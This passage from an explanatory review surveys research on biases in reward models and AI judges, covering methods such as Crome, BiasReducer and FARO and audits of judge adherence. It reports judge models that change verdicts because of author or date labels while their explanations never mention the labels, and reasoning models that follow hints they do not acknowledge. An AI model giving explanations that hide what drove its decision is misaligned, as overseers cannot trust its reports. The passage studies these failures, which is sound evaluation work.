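| Gemma-2-9B | Scalar | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Scalar | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Scalar | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

For the 9B pairwise model, most of the gain over RRM came from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). Giving RRM 50% more data did not close the gap.

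A second test, reWordBench, is closer to a test of invariance. It alters RewardBench items in ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. The 9B pairwise model scored 60.0% after ordinary training, 64.7% with RRM and 72.7% with Crome. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, although its training included none of them.

Crome's median gain over RRM was 5.6 points. The average was higher, raised by gains of 28 to 51 points on three kinds of jailbreak prompt (text meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules). Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM on one alteration, which adds the rival answer's code to each program at a point where it will never run. The addition evidently changed Crome's choices even though it doesn't affect what the program does.

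The evidence on length is stronger. On 761 RewardBench items whose better answer was at least 100 tokens shorter, accuracy was 63.5% after ordinary training, 67.7% with RRM and 83.2% with Crome. The two answers differ in more than length, so this isn't a counterfactual test. In safety items, the better answer is often a short refusal and the worse one a long set of harmful instructions, so some of the gain may come from Crome's improvement on safety.

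Models trained on Crome's preferences gave answers only 4% shorter than those of models trained with the ordinary reward model, but they won more length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark (59.9% against 52.4%). ODIN, an older method that separates length from quality inside the reward model, nearly halved the length of answers, but its models won only 41.5% of comparisons.

The researchers tried several kinds of ties to find out what the ties contributed. One kind pairs an answer with its paraphrase. Another rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. Both keep the original question, so they directly train the model to ignore forbidden attributes in relevant answers. The table shows gains over RRM, in percentage points, for the 9B pairwise model.

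| Pairs added | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pairs only | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Causal pairs and unrelated-question ties | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Causal pairs and paraphrase ties | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Causal pairs and matched-content ties | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Causal pairs and both unrelated-question and matched-content ties | 4.6 | 11.3 |

These results don't support Srivastava and colleagues' claim that every kind of tie beat causal pairs alone. Causal pairs account for most of the improvement. Ties with unrelated questions, the version the researchers chose, raised accuracy on RewardBench but slightly lowered robustness to irrelevant alterations. Matched-content ties improved robustness the most. As the seasons example suggests, a reward model learns to disregard style in relevant answers best from ties between relevant answers.

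### Constraining the model's internal representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, build the constraint into the reward model's structure. Their method, CausalRM, splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The final layer computes the score from the first part only, and the aim is that the score r be independent of the second part, z:

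r ⊥ z.

During training, a separate predictor learns to predict the preferred answer from z, while the reward model learns a representation that makes the predictor fail. The original representation must also be recoverable from the two parts, so the model can't discard information. In mathematics and dialogue, the researchers report more accurate reward models and better performance from the models trained with them, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

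CausalRM is trained without a list of forbidden attributes, which is convenient but also a weakness. If labellers favour long answers, length helps predict their choices, so making z useless for prediction would tend to push information about length out of z and into the part that determines the score. The reported results suggest that something limits this, perhaps a penalty on how much information that part can hold. Still, CausalRM learns only from comparisons, whereas Crome's constructed pairs add an outside judgment about what should matter.

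### Correcting named biases

Other methods correct a finished reward model. In many of these models, the last step multiplies the internal representation h by a list of weights w. BiasReducer, which Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe in *BIASREDUCER*, edits only those weights. For each of seven named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, it learns a measure of how strongly h expresses the attribute. It then finds the direction c in which h varies with that measure, and subtracts some of that direction from the weights:

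w′ = w − λ × (w·c ÷ c·c) × c.

When λ is 1, w′·c is zero, so the corrected score no longer varies linearly with the measure on the data used to find c. When λ is 0.5, half of that linear relationship remains. The researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without reducing agreement with existing comparisons by more than a fixed amount. If the people who made those comparisons shared the bias, their choices limit how much of it the method can remove.

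For each new set of answers, BiasReducer estimates which attributes most affect the scores and combines the relevant corrections. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on human choices that conflict with stylistic cues. The last gain is the largest, but 50.8% is about what guessing would get. In a training run with Qwen3-4B, answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the uncorrected reward but only to 285 with the corrected one, and the corrected reward's answers were rated slightly better.

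The corrections are limited by how well the measures track the attributes they are supposed to represent. The measures had an average correlation of 0.55 with those attributes, so a score can be unrelated to the "length" measure and still respond to length.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjust a reward model's neurons as it scores an answer, without changing its weights. They identify neurons whose activity tracks one of five features of the answer: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They then hold these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. The resulting scores are meant to show how two answers would compare if they were equal in all five features.

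The intervention had little effect on length bias. When the better answer was shorter, the reward model FsfairX chose correctly 77.9% of the time without the intervention and 78.0% with it. A plain length penalty raised this to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the better answer was longer. The intervention caused no such drop. Models trained on preferences from the adjusted reward models did perform somewhat better. For Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX, and from 37.5% to 41.9% with another reward model.

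### Fairness conditions

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, deal with forbidden reasons such as the gender or race of a user or of someone mentioned in a question. Their method, FARO, places a condition on group averages. Let p be the probability the reward model gives to the answer that people preferred. "Demographic parity" requires, for any two groups i and j,

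|average p for group i − average p for group j| ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance the developer chooses. "Equalized odds" makes the same comparison separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly. "Counterfactual fairness" makes it among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age. Despite the name, this version doesn't involve changing anyone's group to see what happens.

Training adds a penalty that grows while the condition fails. The paper proves that the remaining violation shrinks with longer training and larger groups. It also proves that a model trained on the constrained reward is no less fair than one trained on an unconstrained reward, apart from a small error.

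The researchers tested FARO on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. On questions without enough information to answer, the bias score of Gemma-2-2B fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the condition, and accuracy fell by about a point at most. They compared the constrained reward models with the original language model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the fairness condition and how much from the extra training.

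The choice of condition matters because training for one may not improve another. On US employment data, training for demographic parity cut the demographic-parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 but left the equalized-odds gap almost unchanged, at 0.111 compared with 0.112. All three conditions also concern averages, so a reward model that was less reliable for women on medical questions and, to the same degree, less reliable for men on legal ones could satisfy demographic parity while treating both groups badly.

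### Where the list comes from

A language model chooses Crome's permitted attributes, so the approach may replace one opaque set of preferences with another. Srivastava and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against this. On 50 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B agreed on about 3.5 to 3.7 of their five attributes. Crome still beat RRM when the weaker Gemma model supplied the lists and rewrites. The reward model trained with Gemini's help was also not just copying Gemini, since it scored 87.9% on RewardBench and Gemini scored 85.0%.

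This shows that the lists are useful and fairly stable, but they may still be wrong, since language models also share mistakes. The lists also differ, however. For a request to write a 100-word article about learning JavaScript, Gemma listed "format" and Gemini did not. Because everything off the list is forbidden, formatting would be a permitted reason under Gemma's list but not under Gemini's.

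The method does not require a language model to write the lists. A developer could write one for each type of question, or people could review the generated ones, though they would have about 300,000 entries to check (five attributes for each of 60,000 comparisons). Even a perfect list would show an auditor only what the training data was meant to teach.

### Side effects of rewriting

A rewrite meant to change one attribute often changes others. To make the global-warming answer less clear, Gemini deleted an example about forests and the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer shorter and less complete. A reward model trained on this pair could learn to reward clarity, length or completeness.

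The 2025 version of the paper proves that, in an idealised setting, adding more forbidden attributes barely increases the amount of data needed. The proof assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a permitted attribute never changes a forbidden one. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real rewrites don't meet this standard. The ties are partly meant to cancel such side effects by presenting the same rewritten pairs with unrelated questions.

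The researchers also checked for length differences and sycophancy, two common side effects. The answers in the causal pairs were closer in length than those in the original comparisons, and improving an answer did not make it more sycophantic. These results are useful, but they don't rule out biases that the researchers didn't measure.

BiasReducer and the neuron intervention are similarly limited to the biases on their lists. Tools that discover a reward model's criteria automatically could lengthen those lists. Crome's main advantage is that it doesn't need the forbidden attributes to be named, and its success on alterations it wasn't trained on suggests that this advantage is real. But it failed on appended code, which shows that some unnamed biases survive.

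### Proxies

A reward model that scores only accuracy can still favor bulleted answers on average, because accuracy can correlate with bullet points. Suppose the model gives 2 points to each accurate answer and 0 to the rest. If 70% of the bulleted answers in its data are accurate and 50% of the prose answers are, bulleted answers average 1.4 points and prose answers average 1.0.

This reward model ignores bullets by Crome's condition, because reformatting an answer without changing its accuracy leaves its score unchanged. A condition on average scores, similar to demographic parity, would show a gap of 0.4 between answers with and without bullets. BiasReducer's condition would also show a relationship, because the score varies with bullets across the data.

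A developer could close the gap in average scores by subtracting 0.4 from every bulleted answer. But an accurate bulleted answer would then score 1.6 and an accurate prose answer 2.0, and the model would prefer the prose about 60% of the time. Bullets would now affect the score directly, which the rule was meant to prevent. As long as bulleted answers are accurate more often, any score that rewards accuracy and depends on nothing else will give them a higher average. This kind of overcorrection could help explain why some newer reward models penalised wordy answers in the tests by Fein and colleagues.

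Clarity is a harder case, because bullets can change how clear an answer is or seems. A language model asked to make an answer clearer may well add bullets, and causal augmentation would then label the bulleted version as the winner. Pairs meant to teach the reward model to prefer clarity would then also teach it to prefer bullets, which is forbidden. This could arise in practice, since "clarity" is on at least one of the two models' lists for seven of the ten questions that Srivastava and colleagues published. Developers could discard rewrites that add bullets, but they would first have to decide whether bullets that help the reader should count in an answer's favor.

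The answer may differ between forbidden features. Few people would object if bulleted answers scored higher only because they were more accurate. They might object if a permitted attribute such as "professional tone" lowered scores for speakers of a particular dialect, even if the reward model never used dialect directly. A condition on group averages helps here because it can reveal the disparity even if nobody has identified the proxy. But applying it requires data on group membership. A developer who wants to equalise a reward model's average scores for men and women has to collect or infer gender for at least some users, even if the model doesn't need gender as an input.

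## The Arena-Hard Auto audit: whether verdicts follow the judge's own criteria

Unlike Crome's reward models, some judge models grade an answer on each stated criterion before giving an overall verdict, so anyone with the output can test whether the grades predict the verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Arena-Hard Auto, a popular benchmark that ranks language models by having a judge compare their answers to 500 difficult questions. For two of the four judges, the grades explained less than half of the variation in the verdicts.

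### How the audit measured adherence

Each judge compared a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, such as an early version of GPT-4. The prompt listed five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each, the judge wrote a short justification and chose one of five labels, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". It then considered how much each criterion should count for the question and gave an overall verdict on the same scale. The prompt barred judges from using any other criteria and from favouring longer answers.

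The researchers converted the labels to numbers from 1 to 5 and fitted

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error.

They estimated the weights from the judge's own output, so nobody had to specify the right ones. A second, polynomial fit added the square of each score and the product of each pair, which can capture a rule such as "style counts for more when the answer is correct". For each fit,

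R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of the verdicts from their average).

R² is 1 if the formula predicts every verdict exactly, and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values, and the rest of the variance is unexplained.

Suppose there is only one criterion, and four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get verdicts of 2, 2, 4 and 4. The best-fitting line is 1 + 0.8 × score, which predicts 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2. The squared errors add up to 0.8, and the squared deviations from the average verdict of 3 add up to 4. R² is therefore 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8, and 20% of the variance is unexplained. Adding a squared term to the fit doesn't reduce that share.

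But this judge could be following a strict rule that turns scores of 1 or 2 into a verdict of 2, and scores of 3 or 4 into a verdict of 4, so that the score completely determines the verdict. Variation is "unexplained" if neither formula captures it, but it may still come from the criteria.

### The results

| Judge | Unexplained share of variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
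| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The polynomial fit never raised R² by more than 0.04, so squared terms and pairwise interactions account for little of the gap. Reasoning before the verdict helped both models that the researchers tested with and without it, but most of the variance in their verdicts remained unexplained.

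Scores on most pairs of criteria also produced nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations above 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because five nominally separate criteria act almost like one. Conciseness was more distinct, but it had little effect on the judges' verdicts.

Neither problem is visible in the published ranking. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to give each language model a single rating, like a chess player's Elo rating. When the researchers repeated the regression on these ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. They attribute this to Elo forcing inconsistent preferences into a single order.

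Averaging could produce most of the same effect. Suppose stable differences between models account for 10% of the variance in a judge's verdicts and random error for the other 90%. Averaging over 500 questions divides the error variance by 500, from 90 to 0.18, so the stable differences then account for 10/10.18, or 98%, of the variance. A good fit is also easy to get with few models, and one of the audit's settings ranks only 11. If the regression had one row per model, five random predictors would explain half the variance on average, and the polynomial, with 21 coefficients, would fit any data perfectly.

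Random error in the judge's verdicts is harmless in a benchmark, which is supposed to average it out. A hidden preference for markdown doesn't average out, because it raises the rating of every model that uses markdown, and readers can't see this from the ranking. Random error matters more when a developer uses the judge for training, because the algorithm then learns from scores for individual answers.

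### Why adherence might be low

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges fail to apply the rubric as instructed. A judge that rewarded an unstated criterion such as length would have low adherence, but so would a judge whose verdicts were partly random.

Some of the randomness came from the software that read the judges' replies. When the software couldn't find a score, it recorded "no preference". This happened in 0.06% of cases for GPT-4o-mini but in 8% to 40% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setting. Each false tie weakens the relationship between the scores and the verdict. But these failures can't explain most of the randomness for every judge, since QwQ-32B's failure rate was below 1% in two settings where more than half of its verdict variance was unexplained.

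A judge might also have low adherence because it followed the prompt's instruction to change the weights to suit the question. Suppose half the questions are about code, where the verdict equals the correctness score, and half are about creative writing, where it equals the style score. If the two scores are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best single formula gives each a weight of 0.5 and explains only half the variance. A judge that followed its instructions perfectly would then have about as much unexplained variance as QwQ-32B with reasoning.

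The high correlations are evidence against this explanation. If correctness and style correlate at 0.93, it makes little difference which one the judge uses, and the unexplained share in the example falls from 50% to 3.5%. Varying weights could therefore explain a large gap only if the criteria correlate less in individual judgments than the reported figures suggest. That is possible if the reported correlations compare models' average scores, since averaging removes random differences. Feuer and colleagues define a version of the test that fits separate weights to each cluster of questions, which would help show whether varying weights explain the gap, but they report no results from it.

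### Why adherence might be high

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts followed its scores most closely, but that doesn't prove that the scores produced the verdicts. A judge may form one overall impression of an answer and then write all six numbers to match it, which psychologists call the halo effect in human raters. R² would then be high even though no criterion had any separate influence. Explicit aggregation computes the verdict from the scores, so the two always match, but the scores could still come from a single impression.

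High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect either. The audited models ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers are probably worse in almost every way, so even a perfect judge's scores on different criteria would be correlated.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two. Twelve judge models scored 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on five competencies. The raw correlations between a judge's sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, compared with 0.64 for human scores. Sunkavalli then used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each competency. The remaining correlation, which is better evidence of a halo, averaged 0.26.

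To compare judges with people fairly, Sunkavalli also had judge models score the separate traits of two sets of English essays that trained raters had scored the same way. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. These results give no credible evidence that judge models have a stronger halo than trained people, but they depend heavily on the calibration, and in an earlier comparison in the same study the judges had appeared to have the stronger halo.

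Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper judges. This is an easy improvement, but it requires more calls and doesn't eliminate the problem. In the Arena-Hard Auto audit, scoring criteria separately changed the raw scores substantially but left the model ranking largely the same.

### Telling the explanations apart

An auditor could separate these explanations by repeating judgments, fitting separate weights for different kinds of question, and editing the answers.

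| Explanation | Same judgment repeated | Separate weights for each kind of question | One feature of the answer edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Verdict varies | Little improvement in fit | No consistent effect |
| Legitimate weighting | Verdict is stable | Fit improves | Effect of a relevant edit depends on the question |
| Hidden reason | Verdict is stable | Usually little improvement | Irrelevant edit changes the verdict but not the criterion scores |
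| One overall impression | Verdict is stable | Fit is already good | A factual error also lowers the style score |

Repeating the judgments gives an upper limit on adherence, because no formula can predict random variation between runs. In Sunkavalli's study, this variation accounted for 7.8% of the variance in total essay scores. DeepSeek-R1-32B is a different judge with a different task, but if its random variation were similar, it would explain only a small part of the 70.8% to 90.5%.

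Edits provide the strongest evidence because the regression only compares numbers that the same judge wrote. They have to include both changes that should affect the verdict and changes that shouldn't, as in the test by Chen, Chen and colleagues. Even a single criterion may need several kinds of edit. In that test, all seven judges were better at noticing when a scientific claim was made broader than when it was made more confident. At the same level of invariance to irrelevant edits, the difference in detection averaged 12 percentage points. A test that only broadened claims would have overestimated how well the judges detect overclaiming.

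### Bias-bounded evaluation

In a later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) accept that judges are biased and try to limit how much a bias can change the scores. They start with a fixed batch of comparisons and a judge's scores for them. They change one answer in a way that should not matter, such as its formatting, run the judge again, and measure the distance between the old and new lists of scores. The judge's sensitivity, Δ, is the root-mean-square distance over many such changes.

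The method then moves every score towards a centre μ,

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × μ,

and adds a little random noise. The guarantee is that a change of the tested kind has a probability of at most δ of moving the released scores by more than τ. It holds if the centre is fixed,

α × Δ × √(2/δ) < τ,

and the noise stays below a maximum that the proof specifies.

For example, suppose Δ is 0.2, τ is 0.5 and δ is 0.01. Then √(2/δ) is about 14.1, and α has to be below about 0.177. If α is 0.17 and the centre is 3, a score of 5 becomes 3.34 and a score of 1 becomes 2.66, before noise. Reformatting an answer now changes its score about a sixth as much as before, but the difference between an excellent answer and a terrible one has shrunk by the same factor.

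The guarantee therefore limits the absolute size of the bias but not its size relative to real differences in quality. If formatting decided which of two answers scored higher before the shrinkage, it still does afterward. GRPO rescales each group's scores, so in GRPO training the shrinkage would have no effect, though the noise would remain. The noise doesn't secure the guarantee either, because the proof allows any amount of noise up to the maximum, however small.

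The method is more useful to someone who takes the scores at face value and treats differences smaller than τ as ties. They can be confident that the tested biases will rarely create a difference that looks meaningful. The method also needs no human labels and covers every score in the batch, whereas some alternatives withhold a verdict when the judge seems uncertain.

The guarantee, however, applies only to the batch and the kinds of change tested. It covers an unknown bias only if that bias's average effect is no larger than the measured effects, which nobody can check without knowing what the bias is. A small sample of changes may also underestimate Δ. The guarantee does not cover accuracy.

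Feuer and colleagues also use the 2025 audit's results in this method, with √(1 − R²) as a measure of bias. This treats all unexplained variance as bias, so the method would compress the scores of a judge that sensibly varied its weights between questions.

On Arena-Hard Auto, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, and most combinations of judge and bias stayed above 80%. The paper's abstract gives τ as 0.5, but its list of settings gives 0.05, which is ten times as strict, so it is unclear which standard the scores met in exchange for this loss of information. A high correlation is also ambiguous, because scores that closely follow the original rankings would also keep any bias in them.

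### Newer judges

The judges in the 2025 audit date from 2024 and early 2025. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) includes newer models. It covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini and models released as late as March 2026, and reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, kappa was 0.33 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

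On MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, the same three judges scored only 0.40, 0.46 and 0.49. These low scores may be partly due to the labels. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface features of the two answers could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, so a better judge of substance would not necessarily match those votes more often.

Most judges had little preference for answers in either position, but there were exceptions such as Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons. Its test–retest reliability was 0.992, so repeating its judgments would reveal almost no problem, even though a judge should not base its verdict on the order of the answers.

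Norman and colleagues also found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any judge, and suggest that length bias has become a much smaller concern. This conflicts with Soumik's padding tests, in which two of the same models clearly favoured longer answers. The padding tests are better evidence, because a correlation across naturally occurring answers can mix the effects of length and quality.

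Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Given the correct answers for reference, the judges marked 600 answers to very difficult questions as right or wrong, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. This figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the researchers used the judges' own consensus as the answer key wherever at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed.

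The kind of error still varied by prompt. Judges accepted a wrong answer in 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Reducing the judges' reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

Reliability also depends on how much the criteria leave to the judge:

- In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, a 2026 study of exam grading, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores when the judges had a rubric. Without one, scores rose and the judges diverged. The official answer was by far the most important part of the rubric.
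- In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which uses yes-or-no criteria for software specifications, a judge model agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time. Two human reviewers agreed with each other 89.6% of the time.
- On Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, the choice of judge accounted for 16.7% of the variance. Average scores differed between judges by as much as 219 points out of 1,000, even though all the judges had similar correlations with the human scores.
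- On chatbot replies with graded criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch found that three fast models from 2026 matched the human grade 39% to 55% of the time. A fixed guess that ignored the replies matched it 60% of the time, though such a guess can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

None of these newer audits compares a judge's overall verdicts with its own criterion scores, so they don't show whether schematic adherence has improved. Better accuracy makes an improvement plausible, especially where the criteria are concrete.

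An audit may also go out of date when a provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that scoring severity changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

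## The hidden-label experiments: whether judges admit what moved them

A counterfactual test can check a judge's explanation as well as its verdict. If adding one fact to the prompt changes the verdict, a researcher knows what caused the change and can see whether the explanation mentions it. *The Judge Who Never Admits*, from February 2026, reports a test of this kind that used invented labels for who wrote an answer and when. In one of the most extreme results, date labels on short stories shifted a judge's choices by 71 percentage points, and none of its explanations mentioned the date.

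### Swapping the labels

The researchers took 100 pairs of answers from each of two datasets. ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") contains Reddit users' answers to factual questions, and LitBench contains short stories that respond to a prompt. A judge read both answers in a pair, followed by one sentence about each, for example that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. It picked the answer it rated better and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the two sentences, kept everything else the same, and ran the judge again.

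Some labels gave an answer's source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown) or its date. Others gave the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers tested six judge models, each set to choose its most probable output, which removes most random variation between runs. They recorded the verdict shift, which is how much a judge's choices changed after the swap, and the cue acknowledgement rate, which is the share of explanations that refer to the label.

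*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) introduced the method with two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the first answer in every factual pair had the 2025 label and the second had the 1950 label, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 42, a shift of 30 percentage points in favour of the newer label. Neither judge mentioned a label in any explanation, and both instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

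### Which labels changed the verdicts

The table shows the 2026 results for short stories. Each cell gives the shift in percentage points, followed by the share of explanations that mentioned the label. The shifts are towards stories labelled "2025", "educated" or "human".

| Judge | 2025 or 1950 | Educated or uneducated | Human or language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
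| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) | 7 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 11 (0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) | 25 (0%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 25 (0%) |

The judges also tended to favour older authors, by as much as 29 points on the stories, where they never mentioned age. On factual questions, an "expert" label shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points relative to an unknown source, compared with 7 points for a "human" label.

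Gender had almost no effect. The shifts ranged from about 6 points in favour of women to 4 in favour of men, and no judge mentioned gender. Ethnicity also produced only small, inconsistent shifts. A plausible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that developers have trained their models to avoid sexist and racist judgments but have paid less attention to bias based on a short story's date.

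On factual questions, two judges mentioned the labels much more often. Qwen3 235B referred to the date in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, yet their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points. The other four judges never mentioned the date.

Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual questions, while the acknowledgement rate was 2% for stories and 10% for factual questions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* concludes that judges rely more on superficial labels when quality is subjective. The date results don't fit this conclusion well, since five of the six judges shifted more on factual questions. A date is more informative about a factual answer, which can become obsolete, than about a story.

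### What the two measures leave out

The paper defines the verdict shift in two ways. In the main text, it is the proportion of verdicts that change after the swap. In the captions of the results tables, it is the difference between the two rates at which the judge chose the first answer. These numbers can be very different because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the second.

The difference between two rates can be much smaller than the share of verdicts that changed. GPT-4o's rates of 72% and 42% differ by 30 points, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, but as many as 86 could have if 58 switched away from the first answer and 28 switched towards it. Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point difference is large by either measure, since at least 71 of 100 verdicts must have changed.

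The distinction matters more for the labels that seemed harmless. Suppose a judge prefers the answer with the female label on 20 questions about childcare, and the answer with the male label on 20 questions about engines. Swapping the labels would change all 40 verdicts, but the difference in rates is zero. The gender results therefore count against a general preference for one gender, but they don't rule out stereotypes that depend on the topic.

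Small differences are also hard to interpret with only 100 pairs. If 20 verdicts changed at random, with either direction equally likely, the difference would typically be 4 or 5 points. Most of the gender and ethnicity shifts are about that size.

A small shift doesn't show that a judge is good, either. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a shift of zero. Chen and colleagues identified this problem with measuring only invariance. In the 2025 experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story in 85% of pairs when the labels were "human" and "unknown", and in 79% after the swap. Either the first stories were much better or the judge favoured the first position, in which case the labels had less room to affect its choices.

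The acknowledgement rate has a different weakness, because it covers all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect. Qwen3 might have mentioned the date every time the date decided the verdict, in which case its explanations were faithful, or mainly when the date made no difference. Reporting the rate separately for verdicts that changed would help distinguish these possibilities.

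A judge can also mention a label without admitting that it affected the verdict. An explanation that praised the newer answer for its current information would count as a mention, but so might one that called the author's ethnicity irrelevant. Qwen3 referred to ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, although the shift was only 3 points. Someone who read only the explanations might therefore have investigated Qwen3's use of ethnicity but not Claude 3 Haiku's use of the date.

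This ambiguity doesn't arise in the results with no mentions. Claude 3 Haiku changed at least 71 verdicts and never mentioned the date, so it clearly left out something that affected its decisions.

### Whether the prompt forbade the labels

The judge had to choose which answer was better overall, "considering correctness and clarity". The prompt contained no instruction to ignore the labels, which appeared just before the judge's reply. A person given the same prompt might reasonably assume that the labels were there to be used.

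Some of the labels are evidence of quality. A medical answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and an expert is more likely to be right about a point that the judge can't check. A judge could therefore use those labels to assess correctness without breaking any rule in the prompt. This justification is much weaker for short stories, where the largest shifts occurred. The experiments show that judges use information that their explanations leave out, but not that judges disobey a ban on using the labels.

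The format of the explanations limits even that conclusion. The prompt requested a brief reason but listed the verdict first, so a judge that followed this format had already chosen an answer before it wrote the reason. These reasons resemble a note written after a decision more than the reasoning that led to it, although the paper discusses the results as a matter of chain-of-thought faithfulness. A brief reason can also omit a minor factor without being false. If the date only settled close calls, "this answer is clearer" might be accurate but incomplete.

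Judges that reason before deciding might mention the labels more often, but earlier work on other tasks gives some reason for doubt. Marioriyad and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. Reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their chains of thought.

The judges are also old by the standards of late 2026. Claude 3 Haiku, which had the largest date shift (71 points), is a small model from 2024, so its result is a poor guide to the size of the effect in current judges.

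### Telling a judge to ignore a factor

A developer who doesn't want an author's identity to count can say so in the prompt. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, recommend the instruction "Disregard any gender or identity information and evaluate only on answer quality," but they did not test it.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more detailed prompt helps. They trained one small model on 50 clean answers and another on 50 answers with features known to bias judges, such as needless citations or an emotional tone. GPT-4o then scored both models' answers from 1 to 10, once with a minimal prompt and once with a detailed rubric. Gao and colleagues conclude that the detailed prompt lowered scores without changing the relative penalty for bias, but their figures suggest that it did change the penalty, though not consistently.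 With the detailed prompt, the clean model's lead shrank from 0.41 to 0.24 points on one test set but grew on the other two, from 0.42 to 0.81 and from 0.40 to 1.17.

The study also included newer judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers inserted a factual error into a good answer, GPT-5.1's average score fell from 9.20 to 3.38 and Claude's from 8.96 to 3.22, so both responded strongly to a flaw that should affect the score. Irrelevant or false references to authorities lowered GPT-4o's average from 9.12 to 3.94. GPT-4o penalised these references instead of deferring to them, which is reasonable when a citation is false. But the drop is hard to reconcile with how the test was built, because the researchers had kept only altered answers that a GPT-4o judge scored at least 9.

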